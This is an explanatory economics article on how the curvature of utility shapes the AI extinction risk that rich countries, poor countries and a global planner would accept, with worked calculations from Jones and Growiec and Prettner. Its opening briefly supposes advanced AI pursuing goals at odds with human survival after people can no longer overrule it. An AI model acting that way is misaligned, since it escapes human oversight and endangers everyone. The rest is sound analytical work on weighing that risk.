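# How diminishing marginal utility affects the AI risk that rich and poor countries should accept

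## The trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction

Some economists now treat the development of advanced AI as a gamble. Machines could take over most production and research and raise living standards far faster than ever before, or AI could kill everyone. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) attribute the potential growth to machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Human labour would then no longer limit output, and the economy could grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, which has historically grown by 20 to 30% a year, some ten times as fast as the world economy. The same machines could cause extinction if they pursued goals at odds with human survival after people had lost the power to overrule them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) argues that the potential for growth and the risk of extinction probably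 go together, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

These papers calculate how large a risk of extinction a benevolent decision-maker would accept in exchange for faster growth. The answers vary widely (from about 33% down to 4% in one of Jones's models), depending mainly on how quickly extra consumption is assumed to lose its value as people get richer. Consumption here means the goods and services a person uses in a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Because poor people consume much less, the same assumption also affects whether rich and poor countries should accept the same risk.

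Extinction risk here means the one-off probability that deploying advanced AI kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner use the broader idea of existential risk, which also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose the chance to develop their civilisation. The narrower meaning keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves out those futures.

### Utility and marginal utility

Utility measures how good a year of life is for the person living it, with death set at zero. Marginal utility is the utility added by one more dollar of consumption. It falls as people get richer, because they meet their most pressing needs first.

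If two people each get a raise of $1,000 a year and spend all of it, the one who lives on $2,000 a year increases her consumption by 50%, while the one who lives on $40,000 increases his by 2.5%. Under log utility, where each 1% rise in consumption adds the same utility at any income, her raise adds ln(3,000 ÷ 2,000) = 0.405 units of utility and his adds ln(41,000 ÷ 40,000) = 0.025, so she gains about 16 times as much. If the raise were a single dollar, she would gain about 20 times as much, which is the ratio of their incomes.

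Log utility is the case γ = 1 in a family of utility functions that differ in their curvature, γ. When consumption rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by about γ%. At γ = 2, marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so an extra dollar is worth 400 times as much at $2,000 as at $40,000, and the $1,000 raise is worth about 270 times as much. Estimates of γ differ, and the choice matters a good deal. When γ is above 1, utility also has an upper limit, however much a person consumes. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner may prefer not to develop the technology if the extinction risk cannot be brought to zero, and that only utility without an upper limit can overturn this result.

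### Expected utility and the risk cutoff

To compare a gamble with a safe option, economists calculate the gamble's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Since death counts as zero utility, the expected utility of deploying AI is the chance of survival times the utility people enjoy if they survive.

Suppose that all the years ahead of a person add up to 100 units of utility without advanced AI and 125 units with it. At an extinction risk of 10%, deploying AI gives 0.9 × 125 = 112.5 units, which beats 100. At 30% it gives 87.5, which does not. The two options tie at 20%, and that figure is the risk cutoff: the highest extinction risk at which deploying AI still raises expected utility. In general,

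risk cutoff = 1 − (utility without AI ÷ utility with AI).

Doubling both utilities doesn't change the cutoff, so the unit of utility doesn't matter, but the position of zero matters a great deal. If we add 100 units to both sides of the example, so that life is worth 200 without AI and 225 with it, the gain is still 25 units, but the cutoff drops to 11%. This is because a person whose life is already very good has more to lose from the same gamble. Calculating a cutoff therefore requires an estimate of how much better than death an ordinary year of life is, as well as growth rates.

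Jones notes that his planner, who maximizes expected utility, considers a 10% chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and on their view the cutoffs for acceptable risk should be lower.

### Rich countries, poor countries and the global planner

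Falling marginal utility seems to imply that rich countries should accept less AI risk than poor countries. Jones draws this conclusion for people at different levels of consumption. He finds that those in the poorest countries, and low-income people in the United States, would be more willing than the rich to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he explains that this is because an extra thousand dollars is worth a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one. He also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

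The thousand-dollar comparison assumes that everyone gains the same number of dollars from AI, which may not happen. Suppose instead that AI doubles consumption everywhere. The rich person then gets $40,000 more and the poor person $2,000 more. Under log utility, both gain 0.69 units a year. The poor person's cutoff is still higher, but only because a year of her life had less utility to begin with, so the same gain is a larger share of what she could lose. With a curvature above 1, she also gains more units than he does. Either way, the claim that she should accept more risk depends partly on the premise that a year of a poor person's life has less utility than a year of a rich person's. That premise is harder to accept than the claim that an extra $1,000 adds more utility for a poor person, and it needs its own evidence.

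The other claim is that a global planner should accept more AI risk than rich countries would accept for themselves, because she counts the gains of people in poor countries. A global planner is an imagined decision-maker who adds up the utility of everyone in the world, counting each person equally. The claim extends Jones's reasoning, since his model has no such planner and everyone in it has the same consumption, set to match the United States.

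The planner applies the cutoff formula to the total utility of all people with and without AI. Her cutoff is therefore an average of the countries' separate cutoffs, weighted by the total utility each country's people would have with AI. Most people live outside the rich countries, so if those people would accept a larger risk than the rich, the planner will too.

The argument that poor countries should accept more AI risk could fail for at least two reasons. First, the gains may not reach the poor. If AI raises incomes mainly in countries whose companies own the computers and software, a poor country faces the full extinction risk for a small part of the growth, and the highest risk it should accept may be lower than a rich country's. Second, extinction would kill the poor too. A planner who counts their gains must count their deaths on the same terms, and if survival is worth nearly as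 much to a poor person as to a rich one, the case for extra risk is weaker.

### The example world

The calculations use a simplified world of 8 billion people, in which 1 billion consume $40,000 a year each and 7 billion consume $8,000. A separate test case, a country where people consume $2,000 a year, shows what the same calculations imply for the very poor. This country is not part of the example world, so the planner's total excludes it.

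For comparison, the World Bank's *International Comparison Program 2021 Global Highlights* gives 2021 figures for 176 economies. The program converts currencies at rates that equalise what money buys. Consumer prices in high-income economies were about three times those in low-income ones, so market exchange rates would make poor countries look poorer than they are. The program's best measure here is actual individual consumption, which covers spending that directly benefits individuals, including services that governments pay for. As the World Bank's *ICP 2021* explains, GDP per person can be a poor guide to living standards because it also includes investment and net exports. Luxembourg, for instance, had a GDP of $137,948 per person but consumption of $47,419.

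| Country group | Share of world population | Consumption per person, 2021 | Figure used in the calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 16% | about $37,700 | $40,000 |
| Middle-income | 75% | about $9,000 | $8,000 |
| Low-income | 8% | about $2,100 | $2,000 (test case) |
| World | 100% | $12,948 | $12,000 (average of the example world) |

The World Bank reports consumption in high- and low-income countries as 291% and 16% of the world average, and the dollar amounts are calculated from those percentages. The middle-income figure is less precise because it is calculated by subtracting the other two groups from the total. People outside the high-income countries consumed about $8,200 each on average, so the example uses $8,000 for the 7 billion. The example's rich group is a little too small, at one person in eight when the true share is about one in six, and slightly too well off.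 Consumption per person in the United States was $52,654, well above the high-income average.

Using averages at all introduces a larger error than being a few hundred dollars off in them. The 7 billion include people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where consumption was $689 a person, about a third of the level in the test case, and most people in Latin America and the Caribbean, a region that averaged $13,843. When marginal utility falls, a group with unequal consumption has less total utility than a group in which everyone gets the average. If half of a population lived on $2,000 and half on $14,000, the average would be $8,000, but under log utility the population would be only as well off as if everyone had about $5,300. Using the average therefore makes the planner's cutoff too low, provided that AI growth raises the consumption of the poorest in the same proportion as everyone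 else's. If the growth doesn't reach them, the cutoff could be too high. Inequality within countries raises the same problem, since each national average covers both rich and poor households.

The averages may be too high. Such averages come from national accounts, and *Mind the Gap* (2021), a World Bank working paper, compares these accounts with surveys of household consumption. The survey means are about 20% lower on average, and the gaps are widest in middle-income countries, where most of the 7 billion live. A 20% cut would turn $8,000 into $6,400. Anyone using the example world for a real decision should do the calculations with both figures.

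### The order of the calculation

Judging how much risk is acceptable from these inputs takes six steps, and their order matters because most steps use a number from an earlier one.

1. Choose the curvature. It fixes how much utility people at each level of consumption get from growth, so it enters every later step.
2. Compute one country's cutoff. This takes the country's consumption, its baseline growth (the growth in consumption it would have without advanced AI), its growth with AI, and a value for survival. A rich country is the natural place to start, because the evidence on what people will pay for safety is best there.
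3. Value survival where people are poor. Carrying the rich country's utility function down to $8,000 or $2,000 a year gives one answer. Evidence on the choices poor people make about their own safety may give another.
4. Estimate how much of the growth reaches poor countries. A single growth rate for the whole world would settle by assumption the point on which the planner's case most depends.
5. Add the countries together. The planner sums utility over all 8 billion people, with and without AI, and puts the two totals into the cutoff formula. Averaging the two groups' cutoffs by population gives a different and wrong answer.
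6. Compare the gamble with the alternatives. The cutoff says only whether deploying AI now beats never deploying it. Rich countries could also raise the consumption of the poor through transfers, which carry no extinction risk, and governments could spend money on making AI safer. Jones points out that it may be best to wait for as long as the risk can still be brought down, and that a calculation like his applies once it cannot.

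## Choosing how quickly the value of extra consumption falls

The first number to choose is the curvature, γ. Economists who model the AI gamble generally assume that γ is the same at every level of consumption. Measured against a reference level c₀, the utility of a year in which a person consumes c is then

u(c) = v + [(c ÷ c₀)^(1 − γ) − 1] ÷ (1 − γ).

When γ = 1 this formula would require dividing by zero, and log utility takes its place: u(c) = v + ln(c ÷ c₀).

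The calculations here use c₀ = $40,000, the consumption of the rich group in the example world. The rest of the formula is zero when c = c₀, so v is the utility of a year at that level. Near $40,000, an extra dollar adds 1/40,000 of a unit of utility, so v is also the value of a life-year to a person, as a multiple of a year's consumption. A higher v gives people more to lose from extinction but leaves their gain from growth unchanged.

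### An extra dollar and an extra 1% of growth

Marginal utility is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If a rich person consumes R times as much as a poor person, an extra dollar is therefore worth R^γ times as much to the poor person. In the example world R is 5, so at γ = 1.5 a dollar is worth 5^1.5 = 11.2 times as much at $8,000 as at $40,000.

However, AI forecasts are usually about growth rates, and 1% growth gives the rich person $400 a year but the poor person $80. An extra dollar is worth 11.2 times as much to the poor person, but she gets a fifth as many, so 1% growth is worth 11.2 ÷ 5 = 2.2 times as much to her. In general, the value of 1% growth to the poor person relative to the rich one is the ratio of rich to poor consumption raised to the power γ − 1.

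| γ | Extra dollar, $8,000 vs $40,000 | 1% growth, $8,000 vs $40,000 | Extra dollar, $2,000 vs $40,000 | 1% growth, $2,000 vs $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 1 | 20 times | 1 |
| 1.5 | 11 times | 2.2 times | 89 times | 4.5 times |
| 2 | 25 times | 5 times | 400 times | 20 times |

Under log utility, the same percentage growth is worth the same to the poor and the rich, although an extra dollar is worth five times as much at $8,000 as at $40,000. If γ is below 1, the same percentage growth is worth less to the poor. At γ = 0.7, the lowest value that Growiec and Prettner consider, 1% growth is worth only 0.6 times as much at $8,000 as at $40,000.

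If AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, the second ratio gives the relative gain of the poor. The first ratio overstates that gain by the full ratio of incomes, a factor of 5 in the example world and 20 in the test case. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that AI growth is worth 11 times as much to the poor because a dollar is.

The percentage rule also works for very large growth. If consumption rises by a factor G, the gain in utility is

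(c ÷ c₀)^(1 − γ) × [G^(1 − γ) − 1] ÷ (1 − γ).

Only the first part depends on a person's starting consumption, so the ratio between poor and rich is the same whether consumption rises by 1% or a hundredfold. The dollar ratios in the table are accurate only for small sums, because a large sum lowers the poor person's marginal utility as she receives it.

### Why utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1

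Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so a person who starts at $40,000 can't gain more than one unit from growth. For any γ above 1, the limit on the gain is 1 ÷ (γ − 1). When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last and there is no limit.

The next table shows the gain in utility for someone who starts at $40,000.

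| γ | Consumption doubles | Rises tenfold | Rises a hundredfold | Rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | no ceiling |
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |

The choice of γ makes little difference to the value of doubling consumption, which takes 35 years at ordinary growth of 2% a year, but it matters much more for the growth that some people expect from advanced AI. At 30% a year, consumption rises tenfold in just under nine years. With γ = 2, people in a rich country would by then have 90% of all the utility that growth could bring them, so further growth would hardly matter. With log utility, the next nine years would add as much as the first nine.

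The effect on acceptable risk is correspondingly large. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate on future utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts an extinction risk of about 45% at γ = 1 and about 0.28% at γ = 1.5. In several of their cases with γ = 0.7, total utility with AI is infinite, so the planner accepts any extinction risk below 100%. Anyone who finds that result absurd has a reason to doubt that utility is unbounded, regardless of the estimates of γ.

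The ceiling on utility from consumption is the same for everyone, but poor people start much further below it. At γ = 2, growth can add at most 1 unit of utility for someone on $40,000, 5 units for someone on $8,000 and 20 for someone on $2,000. But if AI also cured diseases, the extra years of life would benefit even a person who already had all the consumption she could use.

### How economists estimate γ

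Nobody can observe utility, so economists infer γ from people's choices or from survey answers. The most common method by far uses saving. A person whose marginal utility falls quickly wants steady consumption from year to year, so a higher interest rate does little to make her postpone spending. If consumption growth rises by half a percentage point when the interest rate rises by one point, γ is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. This method assumes that people can borrow and save as they like, but many cannot.

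A second approach calculates γ from how demand for a broad category of goods, such as food, responds to income and prices. Suppose that a 1% rise in income raises spending on food by 0.5%, that a 1% rise in food prices cuts demand for food by 0.3%, and that food takes 20% of the budget. Then γ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.3 = 1.5. The formula works only if the enjoyment of food does not depend on what else a person buys. Other researchers use insurance purchases, happiness surveys, laboratory choices between money now and money later, or income tax schedules. The tax method assumes that governments set rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility, but governments have many other reasons for the rates they choose.

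Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, uses a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent meta-analysis. The meta-analysis pools about 1,700 estimates for the United States and Britain from 158 studies, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The weighted average is 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05.

That interval describes the uncertainty of the average, and the individual estimates are far more scattered. Of the estimates based on saving behaviour, 14% are negative, which would mean that marginal utility rises with income, and 26% are above 5. The average is higher for studies of saving (1.7) than for studies of demand (1.2), for the United States (1.7) than for Britain (1.3), and for older studies (1.9) than for those since about 2000 (1.1). None of these differences is statistically significant once the analysis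 allows for all of them together. The difference between older and recent studies still matters for AI, because the recent average is close to γ = 1, where the ceiling is very high or absent.

Averaging also assumes that every method measures the same thing. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* by asking the same people hypothetical questions about risk, the timing of consumption, giving to others, and how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The median γ ranged from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the question. It was highest for giving to others, followed by risk, comparisons between poor and rich families, and timing.

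In the example world, a dollar would be worth 2.6 times as much to the poor as to the rich if γ = 0.6, and more than a billion times as much if γ = 13.2. A γ of 13.2 is too high to use for comparing countries. The estimate is most likely that high because choices about giving reflect motives besides the value of money to the recipient.

When researchers asked about the same kind of choice in different ways, people's answers had correlations above 0.8. Their answers about risk and about inequality had a correlation of only about 0.3, so the differences between kinds of choice are probably more than noise in the survey.

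### One number for risk, time and comparisons between people

In the AI calculation, the same γ affects how much risk of death a person would accept for higher consumption, how she values growth that arrives over many years, and how much a gain to a poor person counts against a gain to a rich one. The survey suggests that these may need different values of γ.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the parameter that describes how individuals spread consumption over time also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They see no obvious reason why a person's wish for steady consumption should match her caution about extinction. They add that individuals may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity should be to risk extinction, since a population can replace individuals who die. They call this uncharted territory and ask readers to treat their numbers with caution,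 but they still prefer values above 1 for the parameter because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1.

A further weakness of estimates based on people's dislike of risk is that small gambles give values of γ that are much too high. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, argued that falling marginal utility can't explain caution about gambles of $100 or even $1,000, because a person's marginal utility hardly changes over such small sums. Rabin accepts that falling marginal utility probably explains much of people's caution about large risks to lifetime wealth, and the AI gamble is a very large risk.

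Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, objects more fundamentally that choices can't reveal marginal utility without strong extra assumptions. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $40,000 for certain and an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000. Log utility fits this choice exactly. But her wellbeing could instead rise in direct proportion to her consumption, and she could simply dislike risk. Both explanations predict the same choices over every gamble, so data on gambles can't distinguish them. Saving is ambiguous in the same way, since people may like steady consumption for its own sake.

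Happiness surveys avoid this problem, but their results are valid only if everyone uses the answer scale in the same way. Hammitt concludes that the choice "must be judgmental".

Some philosophers and legal scholars, including John Broome and Matthew Adler, reject the premise of the objection. They assume that a rational person facing risk maximises her expected wellbeing. If so, her choices between gambles do measure her wellbeing, and the woman in the example has log utility. Evidence can't settle whether this assumption is right.

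Hammitt's objection has little force when a group of identical people considers a gamble for itself, because the group's attitude to risk is what the AI calculation needs. It has much more force when a global planner adds the gains of people on $8,000 to those of people on $40,000, because she is then comparing amounts of wellbeing between people.

One way to choose γ is to judge how many times as much an extra dollar is worth at $8,000 of consumption as at $40,000. γ is then the logarithm of that number divided by the logarithm of 5. Someone who thinks the dollar is worth 10 times as much would choose a γ of about 1.43.

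### The value in US regulatory guidance

The US government briefly had an official value for γ of 1.4, set by the White House Office of Management and Budget in guidance for agencies that weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. The guidance appeared on November 9, 2023 and applied from March 1, 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). It allowed agencies to multiply each household group's gains and losses by a weight equal to the ratio of median income to the group's income, raised to the power 1.4. With a median of $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.70 for a household on $25,000 and as a little under 10 cents for one on $400,000. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the guidance, and Hammitt notes that the restored version, from 2003, doesn't endorse such weights. The revocation has no bearing on the evidence about γ.

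The economist Kip Viscusi opposed the weights as a reviewer of the guidance. He argues in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* that officials chose the value of 1.4 through a judgement that no outside researcher could reproduce. OMB drew on six kinds of evidence without explaining how it combined them. It did not use the pooled estimate of 1.6, because the underlying data contained 75 duplicate estimates.

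Viscusi also objects to treating everyone's utility function as identical. Choices between gambles show the shape of a person's utility function but not its scale, so they can't establish that one person gets more utility than another from the same income. A global planner likewise has no evidence that the scale is the same in different countries and has to assume it. Viscusi's objection that weighted rules are a wasteful way to redistribute money is less relevant to AI, because a planner who asks how much extinction risk to accept isn't using the answer to hand out benefits.

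Viscusi's most important point for the AI calculation concerns the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. OMB assumed that the VSL rises by 1.4% when income rises by 1%, so that the weights would cancel out for risks of death. Viscusi replies that most studies of American workers, who accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, find a rise of only about 0.5 to 0.7%.

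In the utility function above, the VSL must rise by more than γ% for each 1% rise in consumption, provided that life is better than death. This is because a person who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar γ% less and also has a somewhat better life to lose. If the VSL actually rose by 0.6%, γ would have to be below 0.6, which is far below the pooled range.

Defenders of higher values answer that the formula is too crude to describe how people feel about the risk of death. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone calculate a cutoff for AI, because the cutoff depends on the same formula. A value such as 1.5 fits the evidence on saving but conflicts with the evidence on dangerous jobs. Workers in poor countries may behave differently from American ones, so comparing rich and poor countries requires separate evidence on how people in poor countries value survival.

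### Evidence at very low and very high consumption

Most estimates of γ come from the United States and Britain, while most people in the example world live on $8,000 a year. Acland warns that academics know little about marginal utility outside incomes of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 a year, after taxes and government benefits and adjusted for household size. He therefore limits his weights to between 5 for the poor and 0.2 for the rich, the weights that correspond to those two incomes. He describes the limits as arbitrary and uses them partly to stop effects on the very poor from outweighing everything else.

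The AI calculation includes consumption levels below and above this range. The 7 billion start below it, and the $2,000 test case is one-seventh of its lower end. At 30% growth, people who now consume $40,000 would pass its upper end in under five years.

We can see how much depends on the unknown part by applying the lower cap, which treats a dollar at any income below $14,000 as if it were a dollar at $14,000. At γ = 1.6, a dollar at $8,000 is worth 13 times as much as one at $40,000 without the cap, and about 5 times as much with it. With the cap, 1% growth is worth about 1.1 times as much to the poor as to the rich, down from 2.6 times, so almost all of the difference disappears.

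This is only a sensitivity test, since it is hard to believe that an extra dollar is worth no more at $2,000 than at $14,000. But it shows that when γ is above 1, the larger value of growth to poor countries depends mainly on how marginal utility behaves at incomes that researchers have barely studied.

### Which values to use

Anyone doing the calculation should run it at least three times, with γ at 1, 1.5 and 2. At γ = 1, utility has no ceiling and equal percentage growth is worth the same to everyone. A γ of 1.5 is close to both the pooled estimate of 1.6 and the 1.4 in the withdrawn US guidance. A γ of 2 is the top of the pooled range and the highest value that Growiec and Prettner consider. A fourth run at γ = 1.2 is worthwhile because conclusions about very fast growth change most quickly between 1.5 and 1. The ceiling rises from 2 units at γ = 1.5 to 5 at γ = 1.2, then disappears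 at γ = 1.

Values of γ below 1 have some support from the studies of dangerous jobs and the recent studies of saving, whose estimates average only just above 1. But they also lead to the strange result that a planner might accept almost any risk of extinction. A run at γ = 0.7 can show what someone with very little aversion to risk would choose, but it shouldn't be the main case.

The results for different values of γ should appear side by side. The cutoff changes so steeply between 1 and 1.5 that a single cutoff calculated from an average γ would not describe the results at either end. Averaging the utilities is worse, because with very fast growth the log case produces the largest numbers and would dominate the average, even if the analyst thought it unlikely.

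The analyst should also check the utility of the poor in each run. At γ = 2, the formula gives a year on $8,000 a utility of v − 4 and a year on $2,000 a utility of v − 19. If v is 6, these come to 2 and −13, so a year on $8,000 would be worth living but a year on $2,000 would be far worse than death. People who live on $2,000 a year generally try to stay alive, so a negative utility at that income is a sign that the formula has failed, and the analyst shouldn't include it in the planner's total.

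## Calculating the extinction risk a single country would accept

Once the curvature of utility is chosen, a country's cutoff depends on its growth rates and on the value its people place on survival. Jones calculates the cutoff for the United States with two models. In the simpler one, a decision-maker chooses how many years to run an AI that brings a new risk of extinction every year. In the other, she faces a single risk when she deploys it. The numbers below come from the 2023 working paper, and anyone quoting them should check them against the peer-reviewed version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, *American Economic Review: Insights*.

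### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. If people survive, their consumption then stays constant forever, so the only choice is how many years' worth of growth and risk to take.

One more year is worth taking as long as

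annual risk × value of a life-year ≤ annual growth.

The loss and the gain are both measured as shares of a year's consumption. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who may live another 40 years, which makes each year of life worth $250,000. Consumption is about $40,000 a person, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10%, so the country should continue. Population size and the discount rate don't affect the result because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

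The value of a life-year relative to annual consumption rises as people get richer. The country should stop when this value reaches 10, which is the annual growth divided by the annual risk. How much growth this takes depends on γ.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of AI growth | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

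Under log utility, the value of a life-year rises by one each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. Raising it from 6 to 10 therefore requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and a 1% annual risk over that time adds up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the value rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 after four and a half years.

If the annual risk is 2%, the country should stop when a life-year is worth 5 years of consumption. Americans already value one at 6 years, so they should never start, whatever γ is. The break-even risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. A country with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the annual risk were 1%, but none if it were 1.7%. Jones describes his two annual risks as "completely made up", and nobody can currently estimate the risk closely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

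Jones doesn't apply this model to poorer countries, but it can be extended to them. If everyone has the same utility function, every country should stop running the AI at the same level of consumption, so poorer countries should run it for longer. With log utility and a 2% annual risk, the stopping point is about $14,700 per person, where a life-year is worth 5 years of consumption. A country with consumption of $40,000 per person is already past that point. A country at $8,000 would run the AI for about 6 years and accept a total risk of 11%, and one at $2,000 would run it for 20 years and accept 33%.

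The stopping rule assumes it is possible to switch the AI off, keep the extra consumption and face no further danger. This is hard to believe if AI has taken over most production. Jones's other model drops this assumption. It also doesn't require a guess at the risk, because it solves for the highest risk worth taking.

### The cutoff for a one-off risk

At the cutoff, (1 − risk) × utility with AI equals utility without AI. Rearranging gives

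cutoff = (utility with AI − utility without AI) ÷ utility with AI.

The numerator is what people gain from AI. The denominator is everything they would have if the gamble paid off, which is also what they would lose if it failed.

Each utility is a total over all future years, and Jones discounts later years at an effective rate, r, of 2% a year. Half of this rate is the planner's preference for earlier utility, net of births, which add people to later totals. The other half is a death rate of 1% a year. With r at 2%, one unit of utility every year forever adds up to 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 units.

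If consumption starts at c and grows at a rate g, the total per person under log utility is

total utility = [v + ln(c ÷ c₀)] ÷ r + g ÷ r².

The first part is the value of living at today's consumption forever, and the second is the value of growth. For an American with v = 6, the first part is 6 × 50 = 300. Without AI, growth of 2% a year adds 0.02 ÷ 0.0004 = 50, for a total of 350. With AI, growth of 10% a year adds 250, for a total of 550. AI therefore adds 200, and the cutoff risk is 200 ÷ 550, or about 36%.

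When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of v + 1 ÷ (γ − 1), and it is easier to count how far people fall short of it:

total utility = [v + 1 ÷ (γ − 1)] ÷ r − [(c ÷ c₀)^(1 − γ) ÷ (γ − 1)] ÷ [r + (γ − 1)g].

At γ = 2, an American's utility can't exceed 7 units a year, or 350 in total. She is 1 unit below that maximum today, and the shortfall shrinks as her consumption grows. Without AI, at 2% growth, the shortfall adds up to 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 units, so her total utility is 325. With AI, at 10% growth, it adds up to 1 ÷ 0.12 = 8.3 units, so her total is 341.7. The highest extinction risk she would accept is therefore (341.7 − 325) ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%.

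The same steps reproduce Jones's results, including his results for a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite and people immediately have unlimited consumption.

| γ | Cutoff, AI growth of 10% | Cutoff, immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses 1.01 instead of 1 because his formula works only when γ is above 1, so he gets 35% while the log formula gives 36%. All these cutoffs assume that AI's only benefit is higher consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

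The risks in the singularity column are low because, at γ = 2, even unlimited consumption can't add much for someone on $40,000. Her utility is one-seventh below its ceiling, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of that gap after discounting. A singularity would close the other half, which is one-fourteenth of the ceiling, so she would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1% for it. AI growth of 10% a year would provide two-thirds of the same gain.

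At γ = 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature concentrates on γ above 1. His conclusion that society should be careful therefore holds only if utility has a ceiling, and he shows it for γ = 2 and above. Most of the evidence suggests that γ is somewhat below 2, where the cutoff is higher.

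### The same calculation for poorer countries

Jones makes a claim about the poorest countries but doesn't calculate a cutoff for them. The next table applies his second formula to the incomes in the example world and the test case. The results for $8,000 and $2,000 are new calculations, not figures from his paper. They use his growth rates, his discount rate and a v of 6 at $40,000, so the countries differ only in how much their people consume today.

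| γ | $40,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 43% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 30% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 27% | no meaningful answer |

The poorer country has the higher cutoff in every row with an answer. As γ rises, the rich country's cutoff falls steadily from 36% to 4.9%, while the cutoff at $8,000 falls only to about 25% before starting to rise again. The country on $8,000 would accept 1.2 times as much risk as the rich one at γ = 1, about 2.5 times as much at γ = 1.5, and more than 5 times as much at γ = 2.

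The $2,000 column is the least trustworthy. At γ = 2, the formula implies that life without AI at that income is worse than death, so the cutoff exceeds 100%. The 63% cutoff at γ = 1.5 has a milder form of the same problem. A year on $2,000 has slightly negative utility today, and total utility without AI is positive only because ordinary growth eventually raises incomes.

The table also uses the full 10% growth from AI for every country, and the poor countries' cutoffs would be lower if they grew more slowly.

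A country that acts on its own cutoff also exposes other countries to the risk. If the true risk were 15% and γ were 1.5, the country on $8,000 should want to deploy AI and the country on $40,000 should not, but extinction caused by either would kill people in both. A single country's cutoff is therefore best understood as the highest risk its people would vote to accept.

### Larger gains and smaller losses

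The cutoff is higher in poorer countries because people there have less to lose and, when γ is above 1, more to gain. At γ = 1.5, AI adds 38 units of utility to a total of 333 at $40,000, and 85 units to a total of 251 at $8,000.

The next table separates the two effects for the country on $8,000 by starting from the rich country's cutoff and changing one number at a time.

| γ | Cutoff at $40,000 | With the poorer country's gain only | With the poorer country's loss only | Cutoff at $8,000 |
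|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 43% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 25% | 24% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 20% | 7% | 27% |

Under log utility, everyone gains the same 200 units from AI, so the rise from 36% to 43% comes entirely from the poor having less to lose. At γ = 1.2, the poor's smaller loss and larger gain matter about equally. At γ = 1.5 and 2, the larger gain matters much more.

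Jones mentions only the high marginal utility of the poor. This explains more of the difference between the risks that rich and poor countries would accept when γ is higher, and none of it under log utility.

Readers who reject the idea that a poor person has less to lose by dying can use the gain-only column. It gives the cutoff for people on $8,000 if they had as much utility without AI as people on $40,000 but still gained from growth as the formula predicts. This cutoff matches the rich country's at γ = 1 and is about twice as high at γ = 1.5. Under this assumption, the formula supports accepting higher risk in poor countries only if γ is above 1.

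### How much the other inputs matter

The next table shows how the cutoffs at $40,000 and $8,000 change when one input is changed at a time. These are again new calculations using Jones's second model.

| Change | γ = 1, $40,000 | γ = 1, $8,000 | γ = 1.5, $40,000 | γ = 1.5, $8,000 | γ = 2, $40,000 | γ = 2, $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 43% | 10% | 25% | 4.9% | 27% |
| A life-year is worth 4.7 years of consumption | 41% | 49% | 12% | 31% | 6.0% | 34% |
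| The discount rate is 1% | 50% | 56% | 9% | 21% | 3.5% | 19% |
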